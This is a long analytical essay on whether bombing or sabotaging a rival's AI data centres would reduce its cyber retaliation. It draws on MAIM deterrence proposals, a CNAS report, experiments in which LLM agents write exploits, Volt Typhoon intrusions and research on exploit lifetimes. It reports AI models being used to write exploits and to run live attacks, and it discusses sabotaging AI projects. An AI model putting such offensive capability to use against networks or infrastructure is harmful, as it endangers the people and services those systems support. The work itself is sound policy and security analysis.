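# Striking AI Compute to Weaken a Rival's Cyber Operations

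## What is the case for striking AI compute to weaken cyber retaliation?

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models, along with their power, cooling and networks. Most of it is in large data centres. States and criminals now use AI models to break into computer networks, and defenders use them to find and fix weaknesses. In a war between states, could one side weaken the other's cyber operations by destroying the data centres they rely on?

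A state that strikes a rival's AI compute would hope to reduce the rival's capacity for cyber retaliation, meaning the cyber attacks a state launches in response to an attack on it. It would also hope to deprive the rival's networks of some of the AI that guards them. No single author discussed below makes this whole argument. This section assembles it from writing on AI hacking, the sabotage of AI projects and the protection of data centres, and most of these writers had another purpose in mind.

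### The stages of a cyber operation

An operation against a defended network usually has four stages. The attackers first look for flaws in the target's software, the most prized being zero-days, which are unknown to those who could fix them. They then get in, sometimes with an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control) and sometimes by simpler means such as a stolen password. Third, they extend and maintain their access by gaining wider permissions and moving from machine to machine, and they may leave an implant, which is hidden software that lets them return or act later. Finally, they copy secrets if the goal is espionage, or erase files and halt services if it is an attack.

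Months or years can separate these stages. A state may break into a rival's network in peacetime and keep the foothold for use in a conflict, which is known as pre-positioned access. Stored capability includes this access and any exploits, tools and plans that exist before a strike and that operators can use without running an AI model again. The case for a strike depends a good deal on how much a cyber force relies on stored capability in wartime rather than on new work produced during the fighting.

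### Training, inference and the buildings that house them

Training a model is a one-time computation, but running the finished model, which is called inference, uses compute every time. Engineers measure a model's work in tokens, units of text that are each about three quarters of an English word. An AI agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, can use millions of tokens on a single job. Its users therefore often set a token budget, the most it may use on one attempt.

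The difference between training and inference matters a great deal when choosing targets. Destroying a training site halfway through a run deprives the rival of a future model but leaves it every model it has already finished. To stop finished models from working, the attacker has to take away the machines that run them. This is harder because a finished model is a set of files that can be copied to other machines. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download those files and run them on their own hardware.

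Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for AI calculation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The largest sites hold the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of them and are hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of national AI power built by researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. In the model, this physical footprint is a weakness, because a rival can locate, measure and degrade a country's AI capability when the buildings have known addresses and draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. The researchers estimate that one American site has the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors and uses 751 megawatts of direct power and 458,000 litres of cooling water. An owner cannot easily move the equipment into ordinary data centres. Racks of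 accelerators draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and older buildings would have to be rebuilt to take them.

### Proposals to attack AI data centres

The most developed proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is complete, and a state that expects them to do so has reason not to begin. The proposal is modelled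 on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first.

The three describe the means of sabotage as a ladder, from lowest to highest: espionage, covert sabotage such as quietly degrading a training run, open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, physical ("kinetic") attacks on those sites, and broader hostilities. They argue that the threat is credible because defence is difficult. Satellites can easily spot an undeclared data centre. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground one from hypersonic missiles, and burying it could take three to five times as long as a normal build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

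Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". They want states to get better at cyber sabotage so that physical strikes aren't needed, and to place large data centres far from cities in case strikes happen anyway. They also want rivals to be open enough with each other to reduce the risk that an attacker hits data centres that only run AI services for consumers.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduced MAIM to three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States is the leader. The claims are that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, that China will sabotage American AI projects to prevent this, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney put their probabilities at roughly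 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the previous claims are true, which gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold. Other critics doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace at all.

In the summer of 2026, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the bombing of data centres into the news. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration and now helps to run CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme. The report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes considers what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, but he does not forecast when it will arrive.

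One option is to interfere with the rival's systems. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" tries to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes judges that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a description of bombing as the "final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Bombing is also feasible because, as Stokes puts it, "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

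CNAS recommends an exercise in which officials would work out under what circumstances, and how, the United States would intervene against China's AGI. Both headlines make the report sound more belligerent than that. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The strikes under consideration would hit data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system existed.

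Both works mention cyber operations only in passing. Hendrycks and colleagues give an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure as one example of what a winner of the race might possess. Stokes, as quoted by TechRadar, expects China to use AGI for offensive cyber tools. Neither work proposes destroying compute to weaken a rival's cyber retaliation.

Writers on military computing argue that it matters for more than cyber operations. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) summarises a newspaper article by the retired American general David Deptula, who warned that a shortfall in data storage and computing capacity "could be catastrophic" in wartime. Deptula lists cyber alongside reconnaissance, logistics and targeting as needs. An opinion article in CyberScoop likewise calls the infrastructure that trains, hosts and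 runs AI a high-value target, whose loss could slow decisions and reduce military effectiveness. If they are right, a state would have several military reasons to hit a data centre, and weakening a rival's cyber force might be a minor one.

### Three aims that one strike could serve

A state might attack a data centre to stop a rival's AI development, to punish the rival, or to limit its cyber retaliation. The same strike could serve all three purposes, but each has a different test of success.

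An attacker who wants to stop a rival from developing a feared AI system must destroy training capacity before that system exists, and the result is measured in months of delay. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays the leader by at least six months. Data centres that only run finished models matter much less for this purpose, so a supporter of MAIM can hope to spare them.

A strike meant as punishment only has to destroy something the rival would mind losing. The attacker wants to penalize the rival for something it has done or discourage it from doing it again, so any expensive building will do, whatever its computers are used for.

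Limiting cyber retaliation is a form of damage limitation, the military term for attacking a rival's forces to reduce the harm they can do, rather than to deter their use. The attacker would need to destroy the inference capacity that the rival's cyber units can draw on in the days and weeks of a conflict. A strike could delay the rival's next model by a year without weakening retaliation, because existing models would keep running on whatever machines remained. This aim also conflicts directly with MAIM. Denying inference would mean attacking data centres that serve finished models to users, which are similar to the sites that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would leave alone. The cyber units may well share these data centres with hospitals, banks and the general public.

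The motive for a real strike can be hard to classify. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Iranian state television said the purpose was to highlight the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities (The Intercept, 2026). That sounds like damage limitation and is unrelated to stopping AI development. But within days a semi-official Iranian news agency had published a list of dozens of other facilities in the region, belonging to Microsoft, Google and others, as suitable targets, which looks more like a threat of punishment. The Intercept could not establish whether the damaged centres were used for military work or whether their loss hindered any armed force.

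### The argument in five premises

Limiting cyber retaliation is the only aim at issue from this point on. For a strike on compute to achieve it at an acceptable price, five things have to be true:

1. Cyber attack and defence will need inference at the moment of use.
2. That inference needs large, concentrated compute.
3. Strikes can remove enough of that compute for long enough.
4. People, stored capability and compute elsewhere cannot make up the loss.
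5. The harm avoided exceeds the retaliation provoked.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false, so Delaney's arithmetic for MAIM applies here too. Someone who thinks each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true should give the conclusion only about a 33 percent chance.

**Inference at the moment of use.** *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published in January 2026 by the security researcher Heelan, is the clearest statement that hacking will come to depend on AI. Heelan built agents on two models from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and had them write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, against various protections and with various goals. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus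 4.5 solved four. Most successful attempts took less than an hour within a budget of 30 million tokens (some 22 million words), which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 about 50 million tokens and a little over three hours.

Heelan concluded that we should start planning for a near future in which a state's ability to develop exploits, break into networks and remain there depends on its token throughput over time rather than on how many hackers it employs. If that is right, compute is to a cyber force roughly what fuel is to an air force. Heelan acknowledges the experiment's limits. QuickJS has at most about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in the main web browsers, and the agents exploited known gaps in the protections rather than finding new ways to break them.

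A more important limit is that using more tokens helps with some parts of an attack more than others. In Heelan's account, a task becomes "industrialised" when an agent can search for solutions without human help and can check quickly and automatically whether a solution works. Writing exploits fits this description well because it can all be done on the attacker's own machines. Moving through a live network, keeping access and removing data fit less well because part of the search has to happen inside the target, where one wrong step can expose the intruder and end the operation. Heelan says the QuickJS results are less informative about these tasks.

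This is a problem for the case for a strike, because the evidence that using more tokens improves results is strongest for exploit writing, which a state can do in peacetime and stockpile. The evidence is weaker for the live work that a state cannot finish in advance, which is what a strike would have to interrupt.

There is some evidence that attackers use AI models during live operations. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to generate commands for reconnaissance and data theft in real time. Such malware gets no new commands once it loses access to its model. The same essay describes an extortionist who used Anthropic's model Claude throughout an attack, from surveying networks to deciding how much money to demand. These cases show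 that attackers find inference useful during an operation, but not that they would have been helpless without it.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* observes that AI systems are getting better at finding and patching vulnerabilities. That supports the idea that defenders will rely on AI, though a strike on compute would not remove patches already installed.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that most AI compute is in large data centres, and Delaney calls it very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point considers a possible future in which much economic activity depends on a few dozen very large campuses. All of them are writing about a country's whole stock of compute, the training of frontier models or the civilian economy. None of them estimates how much compute a cyber campaign would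 use, and it could be a very small share of the total. Heelan's hardest problem cost about $150, counting the agents that ran in parallel. A campaign against thousands of networks would cost far more, but that figure doesn't show how much more.

**The strike must disable enough compute for long enough.** There is no serious dispute that missiles can wreck a data centre, and Hendrycks, Schmidt, Wang and Stokes all say they can. How much disruption is enough depends on the aim. Limiting retaliation takes less time than MAIM, which needs months, because a few weeks without inference might cover the worst of a conflict. But the outage has to be more complete. A frontier training run needs a huge number of accelerators working together, while inference divides into small jobs that surviving machines can take over, and a government at war would presumably give its cyber units priority.

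*Clouds of war*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that data centres can serve a state from outside its borders. The computing a country's armed forces rely on may be spread across neutral states, so an attacker who wanted to cut it off might have to strike well beyond the war zone.

**The rival must have no adequate substitute for the compute it loses.** None of these papers argues for this premise directly. The Maryland and Sandia figures lend it some support, because a country that loses its specialised buildings cannot simply move dense racks of accelerators into older ones. The neutral data centres that UNIDIR describes, open-weight models on privately owned hardware, and everything a cyber force has already stockpiled count against it.

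**The strike would have to avoid more harm than it provokes.** That depends on what cyber retaliation can do. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports on an exercise about cyber strategy with AI agents, in which an adversary named Red Kraken acted for China. Three days of disruption at ports could matter a great deal, because it could delay forces and munitions and leaders would lose time working out whether it was a signal or the start of a war. When the American team protected the main transport hubs, Red Kraken shifted to the commercial services left exposed. If a strike on compute prevented several such disruptions, the benefit would be real.

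However, a strike on data centres is an attack on the territory of the rival or a neutral country, and it gives the rival a new reason to retaliate. The rival could respond with missiles, which would still work after it lost its AI compute. Stokes ranks bombing as the option with the highest escalation risk. It also weakens crisis stability (the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first), because a weapon that works best if used early gives both sides a reason to act quickly.

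### The opposing view

The simplest objection is that cyber units have always relied on people and on access gained in advance. Skilled people built Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, years before language models could write code. Hendrycks and colleagues say that, as of 2025, only highly skilled operatives or states had the expertise for operations of that kind. On this view, AI makes a cyber force faster and lets it reach more targets, but the retaliation a striker should fear most comes from implants already in place, which need an order to act but no AI inference. A defender of the strike can reply that a force used to cheap tokens may not keep enough skilled people to manage without AI. That reply concerns a future force and rests on a forecast by Heelan, who offered it as a scenario worth preparing for and said that nothing is certain.

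## What could a cyber unit still do without AI, and for how long?

The fourth premise of the case for a strike is that people, stored capability and compute elsewhere cannot make up for the machines destroyed. This section sets aside compute elsewhere and assumes that the strike deprives a state's cyber units of every AI model they use. The units would still have their staff, their tools and every foothold they held the day before. Their capability a month or six months later would depend on how quickly they lost those resources and how quickly people could replace them without AI.

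### People, contractors and servers

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets lists five ingredients of an offensive cyber force: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He puts people first. Operators work inside the target's network, using exploits and implants that developers write. Analysts choose the targets, and administrators keep the servers running. US Cyber Command declared its Cyber Mission Force fully operational in 2018, with 133 teams and about 6,200 people, although many of those teams defend networks rather than attack them. China and Russia publish no comparable figures.

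Counting only soldiers understates China's cyber force, because private companies do part of the work. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes one that American officials call QTFY. It operated out of a front company in Nanjing, with Chinese government money and some former members of China's military. It had been active for more than eight years when the FBI and the Justice Department exposed it. Its scanning platform held more than 200 exploits, and on one day in 2024 it ran over two million scanning and exploit tasks. Mass scanning like this is ordinary automation, which hackers had long before language models.

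QTFY also supplied other Chinese operators. *The infrastructure quartermaster inside a China nexus state enablement model*, by the American telecoms company Lumen, describes a relay network that hid where the attacks came from, and a preconfigured device that gave operators and customers access to it. Another Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, controlled a relay network called Raptor Train, which had infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most were home routers, web cameras and similar equipment whose owners didn't know that hackers were using them.

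Hardly any of this infrastructure is AI compute. The relays are other people's routers, the command servers are ordinary rented machines, and a library of 200 exploits would fit on a laptop. A strike on AI data centers would miss nearly all of it, except any rented servers in the same building. Court orders have done more damage, with American officials seizing three internet domains and cutting QTFY's users off from its main platforms. Even that may not last, since other contractors remain. In SC Media's *China-linked Salt Typhoon infiltrated state National Guard network*, Nic Adams, the chief executive of a security company, said that Beijing runs a portfolio of semi-independent contractor units, so evicting one takes away tools and money while the others carry on.

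### Volt Typhoon and access held in reserve

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state, is the best-documented case of pre-positioned access. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory from February 2024, describes what investigators found inside its victims' networks. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, issued the advisory with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partners in four allied countries.

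The agencies confirmed that Volt Typhoon had broken into multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the American mainland and in territories including Guam. They assessed with high confidence that the group wanted to reach the systems that control physical equipment, so that it could disrupt them in a crisis or war. One reason was that the group studied the network, stole administrators' passwords and then stayed quiet, whereas spies usually copy documents. In one confirmed case it had reached one control system and could have moved on to a second.

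Some of the footholds were at least five years old, so the group must have gained them by early 2019, well before any language model could have helped.

Keeping access took work because passwords change. At one victim, the intruders probably stole the password database from three servers over four years, and at another they took it twice in nine months. They rarely used malware. Instead, they typed commands into administrative tools already on the victims' machines, sometimes adjusting a command and trying again. Keeping access this way requires skilled people who return every few months. It doesn't require AI inference, though AI could let the same number of people maintain access to more networks.

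Volt Typhoon has also survived several attempts to shut it down. In December 2023, the FBI began an operation that disrupted its main relay network, the KV Botnet. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that when the company exposed the same network that month, one associated cluster that scanned for targets went silent for roughly fifteen days. Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reports that the group quickly set up new servers after the takedown, although researchers saw no traffic across them until September 2024.

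Officials and researchers disagree about how much access Volt Typhoon still has to American networks. In July 2025, senior NSA and FBI officials said the group had "really failed" to persist in them, SC Media reported. But the industrial security company Dragos, in a report on 2025 excerpted by SoylentNews, found that a group it considers highly correlated with Volt Typhoon was still embedding malware in American utilities that year. Dragos's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, said the intruders were getting inside the control loop of industrial processes and taking information useful only for disruption or destruction.

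In October 2026 Lumen's researchers described a second relay network, Silent Train, which Volt Typhoon had started building before the FBI took down the first. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026), the group used it to exploit zero-days in software that organisations use to manage whole fleets of machines, so one break-in gave it access that had previously taken many steps. Over three years of monitoring, the researchers' findings led to hundreds of victim notifications. The most frequent targets were in Hawaii, California and Texas, which host major bases and the communications and logistics that support American operations in the Indo-Pacific.

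Volt Typhoon's operators could build a new chain of relays in under two minutes and used each chain for about four hours on average, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* reports that from early 2025 they kept some hijacked business equipment for one to three months. The relays therefore last months at most, while access to a victim can last for years. A force cut off from AI would have to keep replacing relays, but Volt Typhoon probably used scripts to assemble its chains so quickly, and scripts can run on almost any computer.

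Hundreds of victims were notified and had the chance to remove the intruders, so the NSA and FBI officials may have been right about the networks they knew of. Nobody outside China can say how many footholds remain. Lumen's lead researcher warned against treating the findings as a complete record of the group's activity. Long-hidden intrusions keep turning up elsewhere too. Another China-linked group, Weaver Ant, spent more than four years undetected inside an Asian telecoms provider, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026).

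### How long an attack takes to prepare

A cyber force that had to start from nothing after a strike would be slow without AI. The security company Symantec found that the makers of the Stuxnet worm had registered control servers for an early version in November 2005. The worm did most of its known damage, to centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. Its makers had to learn how the plant's industrial controllers ran its centrifuges, and get the worm into a site with no direct internet connection.

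The attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid took less time and did less damage. Russian hackers spent at least six months inside the networks of three regional power companies before they cut the supply on 23 December 2015. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. A year later, the same group used malware written to operate grid equipment to shut down one transmission station near Kyiv. Engineers restored power in a little over an hour.

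Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studied the Ukrainian cases, argues that operations like these face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, which he calls the subversive trilemma. Speed is how quickly attackers can prepare and carry out an operation, intensity is how much harm it does, and control is how far they can govern the systems they have broken into and the effects they cause there. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the central claim that "a gain in one variable tends to produce losses across the other two."

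The trade-off exists because attackers work inside somebody else's machines. Attackers who hurry know the target less well and are more likely to break something by accident or alert the defenders. A more damaging attack usually has to reach more systems, and each one gives the defenders another chance to discover it. The second attack on Ukraine's power grid fits this pattern, since it used more ambitious malware and took another year of work but caused a shorter blackout.

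Retaliation after a strike would normally have to be fast, so by Maschmeyer's argument it would lose intensity or control. Pre-positioned access can avoid this trade-off because attackers do the slow work in peacetime. Iran, for instance, had cyber infrastructure ready before its cyber headquarters was bombed in 2026. Bahrami and colleagues describe a US operation in Venezuela in which Caracas briefly lost power as US forces entered. They accept that the operation showed timing and predictability, but doubt that anyone could repeat something like it on demand.

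Their larger argument partly supports the case for a strike. They believe that cyber operations have disappointed strategists because of human limits on how fast analysts can develop targets, how many exploits developers can write, how many campaigns a team can run at once and how quickly it can replace what it uses. Russia's cyberattacks in the opening phase of its 2022 invasion were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly. In their view, AI lifts these limits. If they are right, a successful strike would reimpose them on the rival, and retaliation at the level of Russia's 2022 attacks would be much easier to tolerate than an AI-driven campaign. Bahrami's employer, Dreadnode, works on offensive AI, so some optimism about the technology is to be expected, but their explanation of past operations doesn't depend on their forecast.

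Without AI, people can break into defended networks and sometimes cause power outages. They have not been able to do this quickly, repeatedly and in many places at once, except where someone had prepared the access beforehand.

### How long stored exploits last

The best-known evidence on how long exploits stay usable comes from a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, which examined a private stockpile. Ablon's talk *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describes a sample of 207 vulnerabilities and their exploits, collected from 2002 to 2016, in products from 64 vendors. A group the researchers call BUSBY found nearly all of them itself and bought only 4 percent. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* notes that the researchers don't say who supplied the data.

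The study estimated that exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaws they used became publicly known. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. About half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended, so it estimated these lifetimes with survival analysis, a method used in life insurance and medicine that can include subjects who are still alive.

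Ablon also measured how often outsiders found and disclosed a flaw that BUSBY was keeping secret. The median was 5.7 percent over a year and 0.87 percent over 90 days. The figure for the whole 14 years was 40 percent, so arguments about stockpiles depend heavily on the time interval chosen. The 90-day figure is the relevant one for a strike meant to suppress retaliation for a few weeks.

Between 2002 and 2016, BUSBY's developers finished more than 70 percent of their exploits within 31 days, without help from language models. A skilled team that already had a flaw to work on could therefore often produce a new exploit within the first month of a war, even if a strike had taken away its AI.

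Ablon warns that the study's results apply only to similar collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the study measures how often flaws become public, not how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. A rival that does so can quietly protect its own networks, and the stockpile's owner would not know that an exploit had stopped working there.

*Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues on another RAND team, found much shorter lifetimes for 233 publicly recorded flaws from 2014 to 2022. It measured a flaw's lifetime from the last major software update before its discovery to the release of a patch. The average was 126 days for desktop software, 132 for mobile phones and 268 for industrial control systems. For business networking equipment and similar infrastructure it was 1,115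 days, or about three years, but that category had only ten flaws and half of them lasted less than a year and a half.

Much of the gap comes from the samples. Tierney and colleagues drew mostly on flaws that attackers had used and defenders had caught, which leaves out exploits that nobody ever found. They also counted each flaw's lifetime from the last major update, though the flaw may be far older, and only until a patch appeared, not until everyone had installed it. All three choices shorten the apparent lifetime. Ablon's stockpile came from one group that seemed good at finding flaws others missed, which may make its flaws appear longer-lived. A state's average probably lies between the two, and it will be longer for a force that targets network equipment, as Volt Typhoon does.

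Tierney and colleagues also estimated that the Marine Corps would need to spend roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years to replace exploits as they expire and have at least five working cyber weapons at all times. The wide range reflects uncertainty about how long flaws last and how complex the weapons need to be.

*A Matter of Time* (2018), an earlier article by Smeets, argues that cyber weapons in general can do harm only for a limited period, because they depend on flaws that the defender may fix or configurations that may change. On this view, a stockpile of exploits has to be renewed continually to stay useful. The length of that period depends on the type of flaw and access, and on the skill of both sides. Smeets concluded that this favours great powers, which have the resources to keep replacing what they lose, and that states have to fund cyber weapons differently from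 tanks or ships.

An intruder's access can outlast the exploit that created it, because stolen passwords can keep working after the owner patches the flaw. When Citrix fixed two exploited zero-days in September 2026, Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant warned customers that patching might not remove an intruder who was already inside, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Data on exploits are therefore only a rough guide to how long access will last.

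### Is AI making stored exploits expire faster?

These lifetimes all predate AI agents that can find serious flaws cheaply. If agents now search the world's software and vendors patch the flaws the agents find, secret flaws should become public sooner. A force that once replaced a few exploits a year would then have to replace many, and might need AI to keep up. This is the best argument that stored capability is becoming a poor substitute for compute.

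In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find two severe flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. The faulty code was more than a decade old. Another company, Wiz, found the same flaws days later with a Google model. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), which describes both discoveries, also reports that an AI agent found 21 unknown flaws in the video software FFmpeg, some dating from 2003, for about $1,000 of compute. Any agency that was saving one of these flaws has lost it, or will once its targets install the patches. In BUSBY's collection, outsiders found about one flaw in eighteen in a typical year. That two teams found the same old PHP flaws within days of each other suggests a much higher rate, at least for software that many people are examining with similar tools.

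Flaws may also become harder to keep secret once someone starts fixing them. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found an exploit before a public patch existed, starting with only a rough idea of the flaw.

The overall figures are less dramatic. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). If stored exploits also now stop working twice as fast as in Ablon's data, their average life would fall from 6.9 years to about 3.5, still far longer than most people imagine a cyber campaign lasting. But disclosures are a crude guide to how long exploits last, because many concern software that no spy agency cares about. Half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI allowed an attacker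 to run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the rest, so AI may be exposing the most valuable flaws faster than the total suggests.

Attackers have not run short of zero-days so far. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they exploited an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. The rise could mean that AI is helping them find new ones, or that they are using ones they already had before somebody else finds them. The counts alone are not enough to tell which.

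Every disclosure also tells attackers about a flaw that many owners have not yet fixed. Google suggests that most of the growth in exploitation came from known flaws, possibly because AI helps attackers analyse patches and turn them into exploits. An AI agent working for defenders found a flaw in remote-support software, and attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure. Dragos found that a group that passes access to Volt Typhoon's apparent counterpart was reverse-engineering newly disclosed flaws and attacking devices within 48 hours. A cyber unit without AI would probably be slower at this, but it may still be fast enough if owners take weeks or months to patch.

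Faster discovery of flaws makes some stored exploits useless, but it also gives attackers a stream of known flaws. Losing stored exploits makes a force more dependent on continual work, which in many cases AI will do more cheaply than people. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this dependence is growing, but it doesn't yet show exploits expiring within weeks, which is roughly how fast they would have to expire for a strike on AI compute to matter early in a war.

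### A simple model

A rough formula brings these pieces together. Let C(t) be the number of useful footholds a cyber force has t days after a strike:

C(t) = S × 2^(−t/h) + P(t) + f × A(t)

S is the number the force held when the strike came, and h is the half-life, the number of days it takes for half of them to disappear. P(t) is the number that people have added since the strike and still hold. A(t) is what AI would have added with all the compute the force had before the strike, and f is the fraction of that contribution the surviving compute can deliver. The strike changes only f, so even reducing f to zero leaves the first two terms unchanged.

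The table is for a force that starts with 100 footholds and adds no new ones. The last column gives the number the force would have to add every 30 days to stay at 100.

| Half-life | Left after 30 days | Left after 90 days | Left after 180 days | Replacements needed every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 94 | 84 | 71 | 6 |
| 90 days | 79 | 50 | 25 | 23 |
| 30 days | 50 | 13 | 2 | 69 |

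If footholds have a half-life of a year, losing AI hardly matters at first. Without replacements, the force still has 94 of its 100 footholds after a month, and a modest team could replace the missing six. If the half-life is 30 days, the force loses half its footholds in a month without replacements, and needs 69 new ones every month to stay at 100. If people alone could replace only 20 a month, the force would drop to about 64 footholds after 30 days and 38 after 90, and would eventually settle near 29. In that case the strike achieves something worthwhile, though not in the first few weeks.

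By the same formula, a unit's exploits would run down even more slowly than its footholds after a strike. An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a half-life of almost five years, so about 99 of 100 exploits would still work after the first month. If AI made them expire ten times as fast, roughly 89 would still work.

The choice of half-life is the weak point. Volt Typhoon's five-year footholds and Weaver Ant's four years suggest a long one, but these are the cases that lasted, and they lasted in peacetime. In a war, defenders would search harder and cut connections that they tolerate today, and attackers would reveal their access by using it, so a half-life of 30 days is quite possible. But if an attacker loses a foothold by using it to shut down a port, the retaliation has already happened, and the striker should not count that loss as a success.

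The formula also gives every foothold equal weight, but access to one power company near a naval base could matter more than access to fifty small offices. Volt Typhoon seems to choose its targets with this in mind, since it went after only one to five victims in each session on its relay network, and often just one.

The fourth premise is therefore weakest in the opening weeks, when a state would most want protection from retaliation. A force with good pre-positioned access could deliver its first wave of attacks without AI. The premise is more plausible for the second and third waves in a war lasting months, especially if the force has come to rely on AI for replacements and has let its human skills decline. The ability to regenerate is the part of a cyber force that a strike on compute would most likely damage. As Bahrami and colleagues note, the Defense Science Board, which advises the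 Pentagon, made regeneration within a reasonable time one of its tests of a strategic cyber capability.

### AI work that outlasts the machines

Much of what AI produces is files, which can still be used after the compute that produced them is destroyed. So far, the model has left out this lasting contribution. The exploits that Heelan's agents wrote for QuickJS, for example, would still work if every machine that ran those agents were destroyed. A map of a rival's network or a plan for attacking it would also remain usable. In the formula, work that AI finishes before the strike therefore belongs in S rather than in the last term. A state that expected a strike would have good reason to finish as much of this work as possible beforehand.

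*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can turn its own ability into a tool that runs on little compute and does the work without the agent. The paper calls this more general form of storage "bottling". Each agent had 5 million tokens, ten hours and a single accelerator to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, far too little to examine them one at a time. It could write a program, train a small model or combine the two. The three tasks were extracting product details from shop listings, judging whether a product matched a shopper's search, and detecting text written by AI.

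Asking Anthropic's Opus 5 about every item in the shopping searches would have cost an estimated $17,273. Opus 5 instead built a tool that did the whole job for $26.28 and kept around 82 percent of the quality. In nearly every run, the finished tool didn't call the model at all. A tool that never calls the model would keep working after a strike had destroyed every data centre that could run Opus 5, provided its owner still had one modest machine.

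In 48 of 60 runs, the tool performed clearly worse than the model it was meant to replace. In 31 runs, it did worse than a simple baseline, a small model that the researchers trained on examples labeled by a cheap one. A model that did a task well did not necessarily build a good tool for it. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, one of the more expensive models in the test, ranked near the bottom.

Sorting text is also very different from hacking, because the same question applies to every item in these tasks, while an intruder in a live network meets situations that nobody listed in advance. Bottling should work best for the repetitive parts of a campaign, such as sorting scan results or picking out the interesting documents in a stolen archive. It is much less likely to work when an operation goes wrong and somebody has to decide what to do next. The parts that are hardest to bottle are probably those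 where a force would most miss its AI, and also those that human operators have always handled.

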